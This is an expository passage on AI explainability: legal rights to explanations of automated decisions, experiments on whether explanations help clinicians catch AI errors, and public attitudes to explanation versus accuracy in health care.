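The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for refusing them credit. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose the factors it actually scored, but it doesn't have to say how or why they counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

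The commentary suggests that a lender find the main reasons for a points-based score by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who barely passed or all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 10 for credit history. If applicants who barely passed averaged 40 and 35, her credit history is the main reason, because it is 25 points below average and her income is only 10 below. If all applicants averaged 60 and 30, the main reason is her income, which is 30 points below average. The lender may legally give either reason. Like the baseline in SHAP, the comparison group partly determines the explanation.

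In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute and the regulation still require specific reasons, so a lender using an unexplainable model has the same duty as before, though less reason to expect the regulator to enforce it.

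The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 covered decisions about health care, insurance, jobs and housing as well as credit. A deployer that decided against someone would have to state its principal reasons, how the AI system contributed, and what kinds of data the system used. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and then took up another bill on the subject, SB 26-189.

South Korea's AI Basic Act states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result. Companies that supply high-impact AI must also plan how to explain the results and the main criteria, and how to give an outline of the training data. Both provisions apply only as far as an explanation is technically possible. This limit could allow the developer of a neural network to explain very little, whereas the CJEU held that complexity does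 not excuse a failure to explain. Korea's data protection law also lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The old limits largely remain for decisions that use health data, so the change affects borrowers more than patients. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, but UK courts don't have to follow SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet Austria because both judgments came after Brexit.

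### How disabled people challenged care algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process also protects people who receive public benefits, because it requires the government to treat them fairly before it takes a benefit away. Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When many budgets fell sharply, the recipients asked why, and the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. They sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong* and obtained the formula.

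In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts, because the notices hadn't properly explained why people's budgets had fallen. In 2016, the trial court found that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Its developers had discarded about two thirds of their records because the data were incomplete or wrong. The state had to repair the formula, test it regularly, and give people better notices and a fairer way to appeal.

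In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Previously, a nurse had assessed each person using her own judgement. Under the new system, she entered the answers to a long questionnaire, and the software sorted the person into a group with a fixed number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy saw her care fall from 56 hours a week to 32. During the litigation, it emerged that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced some people's hours. In 2018, a state judge stopped the agency from using the algorithm because the agency had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

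The Arkansas ruling was therefore about procedure, and it left the agency free to introduce another algorithm after proper consultation. The Idaho ruling went further and also required the state to show that its formula was sound.

Experts could understand both systems once they had the rules, and they found faults that an individual explanation would probably have missed. For example, "You are in group 7 because of your answers about eating and walking" could be accurate even if the software ignores a serious illness. The CJEU was right that a formula is a poor explanation for a customer, but these recipients' lawyers needed the formula. In Europe, a court or authority can demand it even when the affected person can't see it, so the rules on trade secrets may matter as much as the explanation that person receives.

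### Whether technical methods can satisfy the law

Many firms will try to meet these duties with post hoc methods. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect such methods with the law fails to do so. This doesn't prove that no method could comply, but a firm that picks a method because a paper calls it legally suitable should be careful.

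*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) derives requirements for explanations from data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the duties of company directors and others who manage affairs on someone else's behalf. Each area of law requires explanations with different properties, and existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. Their main shortcomings are a lack of correctness, which is much the same as faithfulness, and a lack of confidence estimates for the explanations. Unfaithful explanations are a serious problem under the GDPR because they don't describe the principles "actually applied".

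*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to rank explanation methods. A legal expert sorted the Act's requirements by who receives the explanation and what it covers. The researchers recorded whether each requirement makes faithfulness, robustness or low complexity mandatory, desirable or neither. The ranking can help a developer choose between methods, but even the highest-ranked method may not meet a court's expectations.

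An explanation must be comprehensible as well as faithful. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal scholars expect from explanations, treats comprehensibility as a condition of an explanation's legal validity and as something people need to exercise their other rights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations fail on this point because their outputs are aimed at developers and alien to people without experience of machine learning. Using credit scoring as its example, the paper accepts that consumers should receive a rationale for the decision. A chart of SHAP values could help the lender's staff write that rationale, but sending the consumer the chart would probably not satisfy the CJEU.

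### Decisions these rights don't reach

The largest gap in health care concerns decisions that a doctor makes with a medical device. If the doctor considers the output and reaches her own conclusion, the decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR generally doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply either if the device has no use listed in Annex III. The patient then has to rely on other rules, especially informed consent. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) treats informed consent as the main legal source of transparency towards patients. But consent concerns a treatment the patient is about to receive, so it offers little to someone whom a system has left off a list without their knowledge.

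Article 86 may also recreate the problem that the CJEU solved in SCHUFA, because it places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought the system from a vendor and know little about how it works. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. A hospital or benefits agency can require that evidence in its purchase contract, but it must do so before anyone asks for an explanation.

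An individual right to an explanation is also poorly suited to finding unfairness between groups, such as the racial gap in the hospital risk score. And it doesn't guarantee that the reasons given are good ones. An insurer could explain clearly and truthfully that it raised a woman's premium because of her postcode, and she would need a different legal rule to challenge the increase.

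## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

When a doctor makes the final decision, her patient depends on her to notice if the AI system's advice is wrong. Supporters of explainability argue that a doctor who can see why a system gave its advice will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers test this claim by giving some clinicians advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one, then comparing their decisions.

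The usual name for the goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. To measure either one properly, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. If she already agreed with the system, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on it. The informative cases are those in which only one of them was right at first, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts them roughly like this:

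| Who was right at first | Clinician changes her answer | Clinician keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| Only the clinician | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Overall accuracy can rise even if overreliance gets worse. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, a doctor alone would get 70 right and the system 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 56 questions, only the system on 24, only the doctor on 14, and neither on 6. If she accepts the system's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gets 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 right.

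An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases, an AI system is right in 80, and their errors are independent. If she defers to the system in half of their disagreements, she gets 75 cases right on average and corrects 7 of the system's 20 mistakes. If an explanation makes the advice more persuasive without helping her judge it, she might defer three quarters of the time. She would then get 77.5 right but correct only 3.5 mistakes. With a system that was right in only 60 cases, the same change would lower her score from 65 to 62.5.

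### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also received image-based explanations of the predictions.

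| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73.0 percent accuracy without AI. With explanations, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they lost when using the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

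Some of the explanations made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A highlighted area shows which part of the image affected the output, but the clinician still has to work out how it did so and whether that makes medical sense.

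Clinicians follow bad advice from people as well as from AI. In the 2021 experiment *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered the doctors' accuracy, whichever label it carried.

### Skin cancer, brain scans and chest X-rays

Later studies of medical images have found small gains at best. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed each of 76 dermatologists 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists first diagnosed the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with an added explanation that described the relevant features and marked them on the image. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9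 to 82.7 percent. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

Everyone saw the explained version second, so practice may account for part of the rise. Chanda and colleagues doubt this because doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. More importantly, they found no significant difference between the two rounds in the cases where the AI was wrong. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked more closely at cases where they disagreed with the AI, but they did so with or without explanations.

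The results for brain scans are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

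Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied why explanations sometimes mislead. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge a model's findings on chest X-rays, and chose the cases so that the model was right 70 percent of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance on the model. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions.

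Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree with the model. In another, it wrongly suggested a collapsed lung with a poor explanation, which helped participants see the mistake. A poor explanation could also make participants less likely to accept a correct finding. Explanations therefore help clinicians catch errors if wrong advice tends to come with visibly bad reasons, which would not be true of a system that can write a sensible medical argument for any diagnosis.

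### Language models that give reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others received one of three forms of help from GPT-4, a language model from 2023: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

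Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who worked alone. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every group, though they note that this leaves out cases where the help mattered most.

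The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30.4 percent of answers in the step-by-step group repeated the wrong diagnosis, compared with 30.6 percent in the group given only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning looks better only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, where 80 percent of answers repeated the error.

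The step-by-step reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, but mainly when the explanation contained errors. In those cases, they accepted the correct diagnosis 94.0 percent of the time with the reasoning and 81.2 percent of the time with the diagnosis alone. When the explanation was correct, the rates were almost the same. The reasoning seems to have persuaded radiologists more than it helped them check the diagnosis, although the cases behind the two sets of figures may differ.

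Outside medicine, *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether a language model's written analysis helped people who were using an AI model to predict incomes and whether offenders would be arrested again. Adding the analysis didn't significantly change participants' accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

### What the reviews find

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered trust in it, as intended.

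The evidence varies in quality. The review of medical imaging rates only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. Some favourable studies also can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, gave participants only correct advice.

Explanations have helped in some cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review from 2026, describes a study in which clinicians received a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved their overall performance, measured as agreeing with the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones.

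Some of this variation is expected from the arithmetic above, because a persuasive explanation helps when the system is good and does harm when it is bad. The effect also depends on who receives the explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) reported an experiment in which doctors who weren't specialists in the task benefited. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found no significant benefit for experienced experts. Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally accept AI advice less often, which protects them from some of its mistakes but also leads them to reject some correct advice.

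### Confidence and trust

Explanations can change how clinicians feel about a system without improving their decisions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy first without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The predictions reduced their errors. The explanations did not significantly change their trust in the model or how much they relied on it, but their confidence kept rising, perhaps because they were doing the task for the third time. An earlier skin cancer study by Chanda's group found that explanations raised confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy.

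What clinicians say about AI advice can differ from how they use it. The sleep-medicine paper on arousal diagnostics cites earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rated all three kinds of help about equally useful, although only one clearly improved accuracy. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations help them catch more errors.

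### Hotel reviews, recruiters and consultants

Buijsman collects experiments from outside medicine which show that a more accurate system doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those without AI were right 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was 86 percent accurate. When the second group disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases, though they would have done far better by always copying it.

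In a study of 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85 percent accurate AI assistant did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one. The group with the more accurate assistant also spent less time on the task and clicked through less of the material. More experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate assistant and worse with the more accurate one.

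These results may not carry over to hospitals. People who judge hotel reviews do barely better than chance, so they have little knowledge to check the advice against, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A doctor has years of training, can examine the patient, and may be held responsible for a mistake. But the recruiters were also professionals doing familiar work, and a doctor on a busy ward has at least as much reason to save effort as they did.

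Buijsman reports that counterfactuals and charts of influential inputs have produced little or no improvement in such experiments. He thinks these methods never gave participants a real understanding of the system, because participants also got no better at predicting its outputs, so he doesn't conclude that explanations in general are useless. His interpretation is plausible, but hospitals can only buy methods that already exist.

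He also cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make the advice easy to check reduced overreliance and improved performance. In another experiment, a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles. Those who received only its answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it when its accuracy fell. In medicine, the nearest equivalent to easily checked explanations is probably the step-by-step display in OncoFlow, the cancer treatment tool.

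### Stated uncertainty, training and independent opinions

A system can report how certain it is about each case, which might help clinicians decide which cases to check more carefully. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this approach. In one, reporting certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the system reported that it was very certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not other clinicians.

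A single accuracy figure for the whole system seems to help people catch errors even less. In an experiment that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and still 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

Training hasn't helped as hoped either. Among 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4 for a business problem that it handled badly gave answers 23 percent worse than those who worked without it. The drop was 29 percent for consultants who had received a short training session and 16 percent for those who hadn't. Buijsman suspects that the training made them more willing to copy GPT-4's answers. In Jackson and colleagues' review, knowing more about AI either made no difference to clinicians' decisions or made those decisions worse. None of the review's 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their own performance,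 which seems a more promising kind of training because it would show them which advice they wrongly accept or reject.

Radiology research on letting the AI read second suggests that asking doctors for an opinion before they see the AI's advice should help them judge independently. But independence helps only if doctors are right often enough. The only study in the review that tested the order found better performance when the advice came first. Doctors who have already given an answer may stick to it even when it is wrong, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

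*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a way to use independent opinions without asking anyone to weigh the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person breaks the tie. In the earlier example, the doctor and the system agree on the right answer in 56 of 100 cases and disagree in 38. A second doctor who is right 70 percent of the time would settle 26.6 of those 38 correctly, bringing the total to 82.6, compared with 70 for the first doctor alone and 80 for the system alone. The method would require a second doctor in 38 percent of cases.

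This method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1 percent of the time and so were poor at breaking ties. It also depends on the doctors and the AI making different mistakes. If a shadow on the scan misleads all of them, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### How much a human check is worth

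Most teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone, according to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. The step-by-step group avoided repeating about 70 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but it also rejected some of the correct ones. Since the group still did worse than GPT-4 overall, it must have found the right diagnosis in well under half of the cases GPT-4 got wrong, which means the radiologists often rejected a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one.

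Some doctors now argue that clinicians should no longer check AI's work. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla wrote in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with or without AI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI can outperform people who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such tests don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

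The experiments don't settle this dispute, because they mostly use written cases and images that researchers selected in advance. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics. Jackson and colleagues also mention deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes didn't change. The main problem in those hospitals was that clinicians relied on the system too little, and doctors who ignore a system's advice are unlikely to be checking it for errors.

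A human check is probably most useful when a doctor knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in her record. It helps much less with a systematic fault like the one in the JAMA trial, where clinicians' accuracy fell 11 points and explanations recovered little of the loss. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch such faults should test them by including known errors in simulated cases and counting how many they correct.

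## What explanations do for patients and other affected people

A doctor can use an explanation to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. The patient often hears about the decision only afterwards. She may want to understand what happened, judge whether the hospital treated her fairly, contest the decision, or find out how to get a different result next time.

An explanation can do some of these things well and others badly. Suppose the US hospital with the risk score tells a sick patient that it left her out of its care programme because her medical costs were low last year. This is easy to understand and shows her that the rule is unfair to people who are ill but rarely get treatment. It also helps her somewhat in contesting the result, since she could point to serious illnesses that cost little. But it is poor advice, because the hospital might truthfully add that two more emergency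 visits would have got her in.

In several studies, researchers have asked the public how much explanations matter. The answers show what people value, but not whether they would understand an explanation or be able to use it.

### What two citizens' juries chose

In February 2019, two juries of 18 members of the British public, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jurors heard from expert witnesses, discussed four cases in small groups and then voted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped fund the work.

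In each case the jurors chose between three imaginary systems.

| Case | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | Almost no explanation, more accurate than an expert | Jurors who thought an explanation at least fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
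| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney case, at least ten of the jurors who thought an explanation was important must have voted for the system that gave almost none, because they would not give up accuracy to get one.

Jurors said that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis, and that accuracy saves lives. Accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment, because they doubted that any job has a single best candidate and because rejected applicants could use the feedback to improve. In the criminal justice case, some jurors doubted that software could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all.

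One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where people only need to know that they have won. That may be true of the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient the system passes over is much like a rejected job applicant, and jurors cared far more about explanations for job applicants. One juror did worry that the data would favour people who were already relatively well. The votes may therefore depend partly on whose position the jurors imagined, so applying them to systems that ration care, such as the hospital risk score, is risky.

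The witnesses may also have influenced the result. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. The organisers also told jurors to assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which is often small or absent for tables of patient data. The votes aren't evidence that people would choose an opaque system over an equally accurate interpretable one.

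Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not entitle people to an explanation of every AI decision, and that policymakers should consider different rules for different fields. But even in the stroke case, 10 of the 36 jurors thought an explanation was important. A right to ask for one would serve those people without forcing explanations on the others. The jurors' votes are a reason to oppose such a right only if the right would lead hospitals to use less accurate systems.

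### Larger surveys

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that each of 20 AI applications be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 out of 5. Ratings were highest for parole reviews and lowest for software that organises photographs. Average ratings were similar in samples matched to the US and UK populations, at 3.70 and 3.68.

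People cared about getting an explanation roughly as much when the AI only made a recommendation as when it made the decision. The GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions therefore leaves out many cases in which people would want one.

Another study varied details of the same application, such as the severity of the flu or the scarcity of the vaccine. Higher stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Many health systems involve both high stakes and scarcity.

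Participants then used a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but couldn't be explained and one that was "completely explainable" but not accurate at all. On average they leaned towards accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in a representative US sample of 1,344. They leaned slightly further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions in which people had rated explanations most important.

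This preference was weaker than the juries' votes on health. In the larger sample, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral midpoint, so many participants probably leaned the other way. The effect of the stakes was tiny. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. The slider can't measure how many percentage points of accuracy people would give up for an explanation, which a hospital choosing between two real products would need to know.

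*How does public feel about artificial intelligence AI*, from the British social research organisation NatCen, reports the opposite preference. The British public put explainability ahead of accuracy when asked to choose. But the survey asked about AI technologies in general, whereas the juries considered specific medical cases and leaned more towards explainability outside medicine. The results are therefore compatible, and a survey about AI in general is a poor guide to what patients want.

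Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

### Wanting to know that AI was used

A patient may want to know that a hospital used AI without wanting to know how the AI works. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, gathered evidence on both.

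In March 2026, the charity National Voices held online workshops for the Commission with 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability. Participants wanted to know when AI was in use, what part it played in their care and what choices they had. They prioritised accountability for harm over technical explanations. The Commission's open meeting in May drew 180 questions from the public and others, which also focused more on clear communication than on technical detail.

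Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes a larger exercise, with 78 people in workshops online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Accuracy was their top priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They also wanted human oversight, especially of diagnosis. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*, likewise found that public support depends on strong safeguards, and that accuracy and human oversight are essential.

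Explanations ranked higher in other parts of the Commission's research. In a December 2025 survey, 2,214 UK adults put explainability among their main priorities for regulation, along with patient safety and accountability. MHRA (2026) summarises 761 responses to a public call for evidence and lists transparency and explainability as one of ten key findings. However, those respondents chose to take part, and patients and professionals wanted clear explanations of a system's outputs, but health care providers wanted more openness from vendors before buying.

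People seem to agree most that they should be told when AI is involved. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports on a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff. The Commission, which used the survey, found that the public strongly prefers to be told when AI is used, particularly for riskier purposes. Many people are not currently told. More than a quarter of the 2,214 adults surveyed in December did not know where the health service uses AI, and *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI affects them.

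People who don't know that a system assessed them are unlikely to ask how it did so. Every other use of an explanation therefore depends on notifying them, which takes little effort.

### Whether explanations make people accept wrong decisions

Most of this research uses hypothetical decisions. A review for the Commission covered 32 UK studies of public attitudes to AI in health care published since 2020, and found that most used hypothetical scenarios and that samples were often small and unrepresentative. None of the juries and surveys above tested whether people understood an explanation of a real decision, followed anyone through an appeal, or measured effects on health.

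People can want an explanation that doesn't help them. One worry is that an agency might give a pleasant, plausible explanation for a poor decision, and the person might then accept the decision. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending system that seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. The appearance of an explanation might similarly attract people to a bad system, though they may be more careful about their health than about jokes.

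The explanation could also be deliberately misleading. Popoola and Sheppard review research showing that developers can manipulate SHAP and LIME so that a discriminatory model appears to make decisions for fair reasons, a practice called fairwashing. An applicant who sees only her own explanation would have almost no chance of noticing. The research shows that this deception is possible, but not how often it happens or how many people it would persuade.

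In experiments, doctors and medical students relied too much on a chest X-ray system when it gave written explanations. This is some further reason for concern about patients, who usually know less medicine and so have less to check an explanation against. But people harmed by a decision have a strong motive to look for faults in it, which the participants lacked.

A frank explanation can make people less willing to accept a bad decision. When one allocation of Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". According to Nussberger and colleagues, it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Once the rules were known, it was clear the officials were responsible for the result.

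To find out which effect is more common, researchers need to know which decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency refuses home care to 1,000 people, 200 of them by mistake. The appeal rates in this table are invented.

| Letter to the applicant | Correct refusals appealed | Wrong refusals appealed | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 160 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 200 |
| Informative explanation | 80 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 160 |
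| Merely reassuring explanation | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 100 |

The informative letter doubles the number of mistakes that people challenge, and the reassuring letter halves it. But total appeals fall with both letters, and most with the reassuring one. An agency that took fewer appeals as a sign of satisfaction would choose the worst letter. To avoid this, it could have independent assessors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

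The same problem affects studies of perceived fairness. If an explanation raises fairness ratings by the same amount for fair and unfair decisions, it has made people more trusting without helping them judge which decisions are fair. A simple test of understanding would be to change one fact in a person's record and ask her to predict whether the decision would change.

The surveys show that people want to be able to contest decisions. In NatCen's research, 65 percent said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human, and 61 percent if they could get information on how decisions are made. Those figures measure comfort, and many people who like having a right of appeal may never use it. The Idaho and Arkansas court cases are better evidence about contesting decisions, because the people who brought them faced cuts to their care.

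### Explaining a cancer diagnosis

The citizens' juries helped shape guidance on explaining AI decisions that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance includes a worked example, ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, in which a hospital uses a neural network to look for tumours on MRI scans. The network is opaque, so its developers add heat maps that highlight the suspicious area. The radiologist passes the result to the oncologist, who explains it to the patient.

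The example divides the explanation into six parts. The doctor gives the first four in person, supported by printed or emailed information, and the other two on paper, by email or through an app. The wording and figures below are invented to show what each part might contain.

| Part | What the patient might learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | "The software marked this area of your scan as a likely tumour. The radiologist examined it and agrees." |
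| Impact | "You need a biopsy to confirm this, and we have booked one for Tuesday." |
| Responsibility | "Dr Shah is responsible for your diagnosis, and you can question her about it." |
| Safety and performance | "In tests, the software found 90 of every 100 tumours and wrongly marked 8 of every 100 healthy people." |
| Data | "It learned from the scans of 20,000 patients at five hospitals." |
| Fairness | "Few of those patients were under 40, so a second radiologist checks younger patients' scans." |

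Only the rationale includes any information about how the software reached its result for this patient, and even that part relies heavily on the radiologist's opinion. The hospital could provide the other five parts without knowing how the network operates, and they are probably more useful to a patient deciding what to do next.

The rationale is also the least reliable part of the explanation. The ICO suggests showing patients the highlighted scan as an intuitive way to help them understand. But some heat maps barely change when researchers scramble the network, and a patient cannot tell whether hers is one of them. It would be safer to tell patients that the image shows where the software and the radiologist suspect a tumour, without claiming that it shows the software's reasons.

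Performance figures can also mislead patients. A patient whose scan the software has marked may hear that it finds 90 percent of tumours and think she has a 90 percent chance of having one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people scanned have a tumour. The software marks 18 of them, but also about 78 of the 980 healthy people. Fewer than one in five of the people it marks has a tumour, before doctors consider other evidence. The patient needs this figure, and her doctor has to work it out for her.

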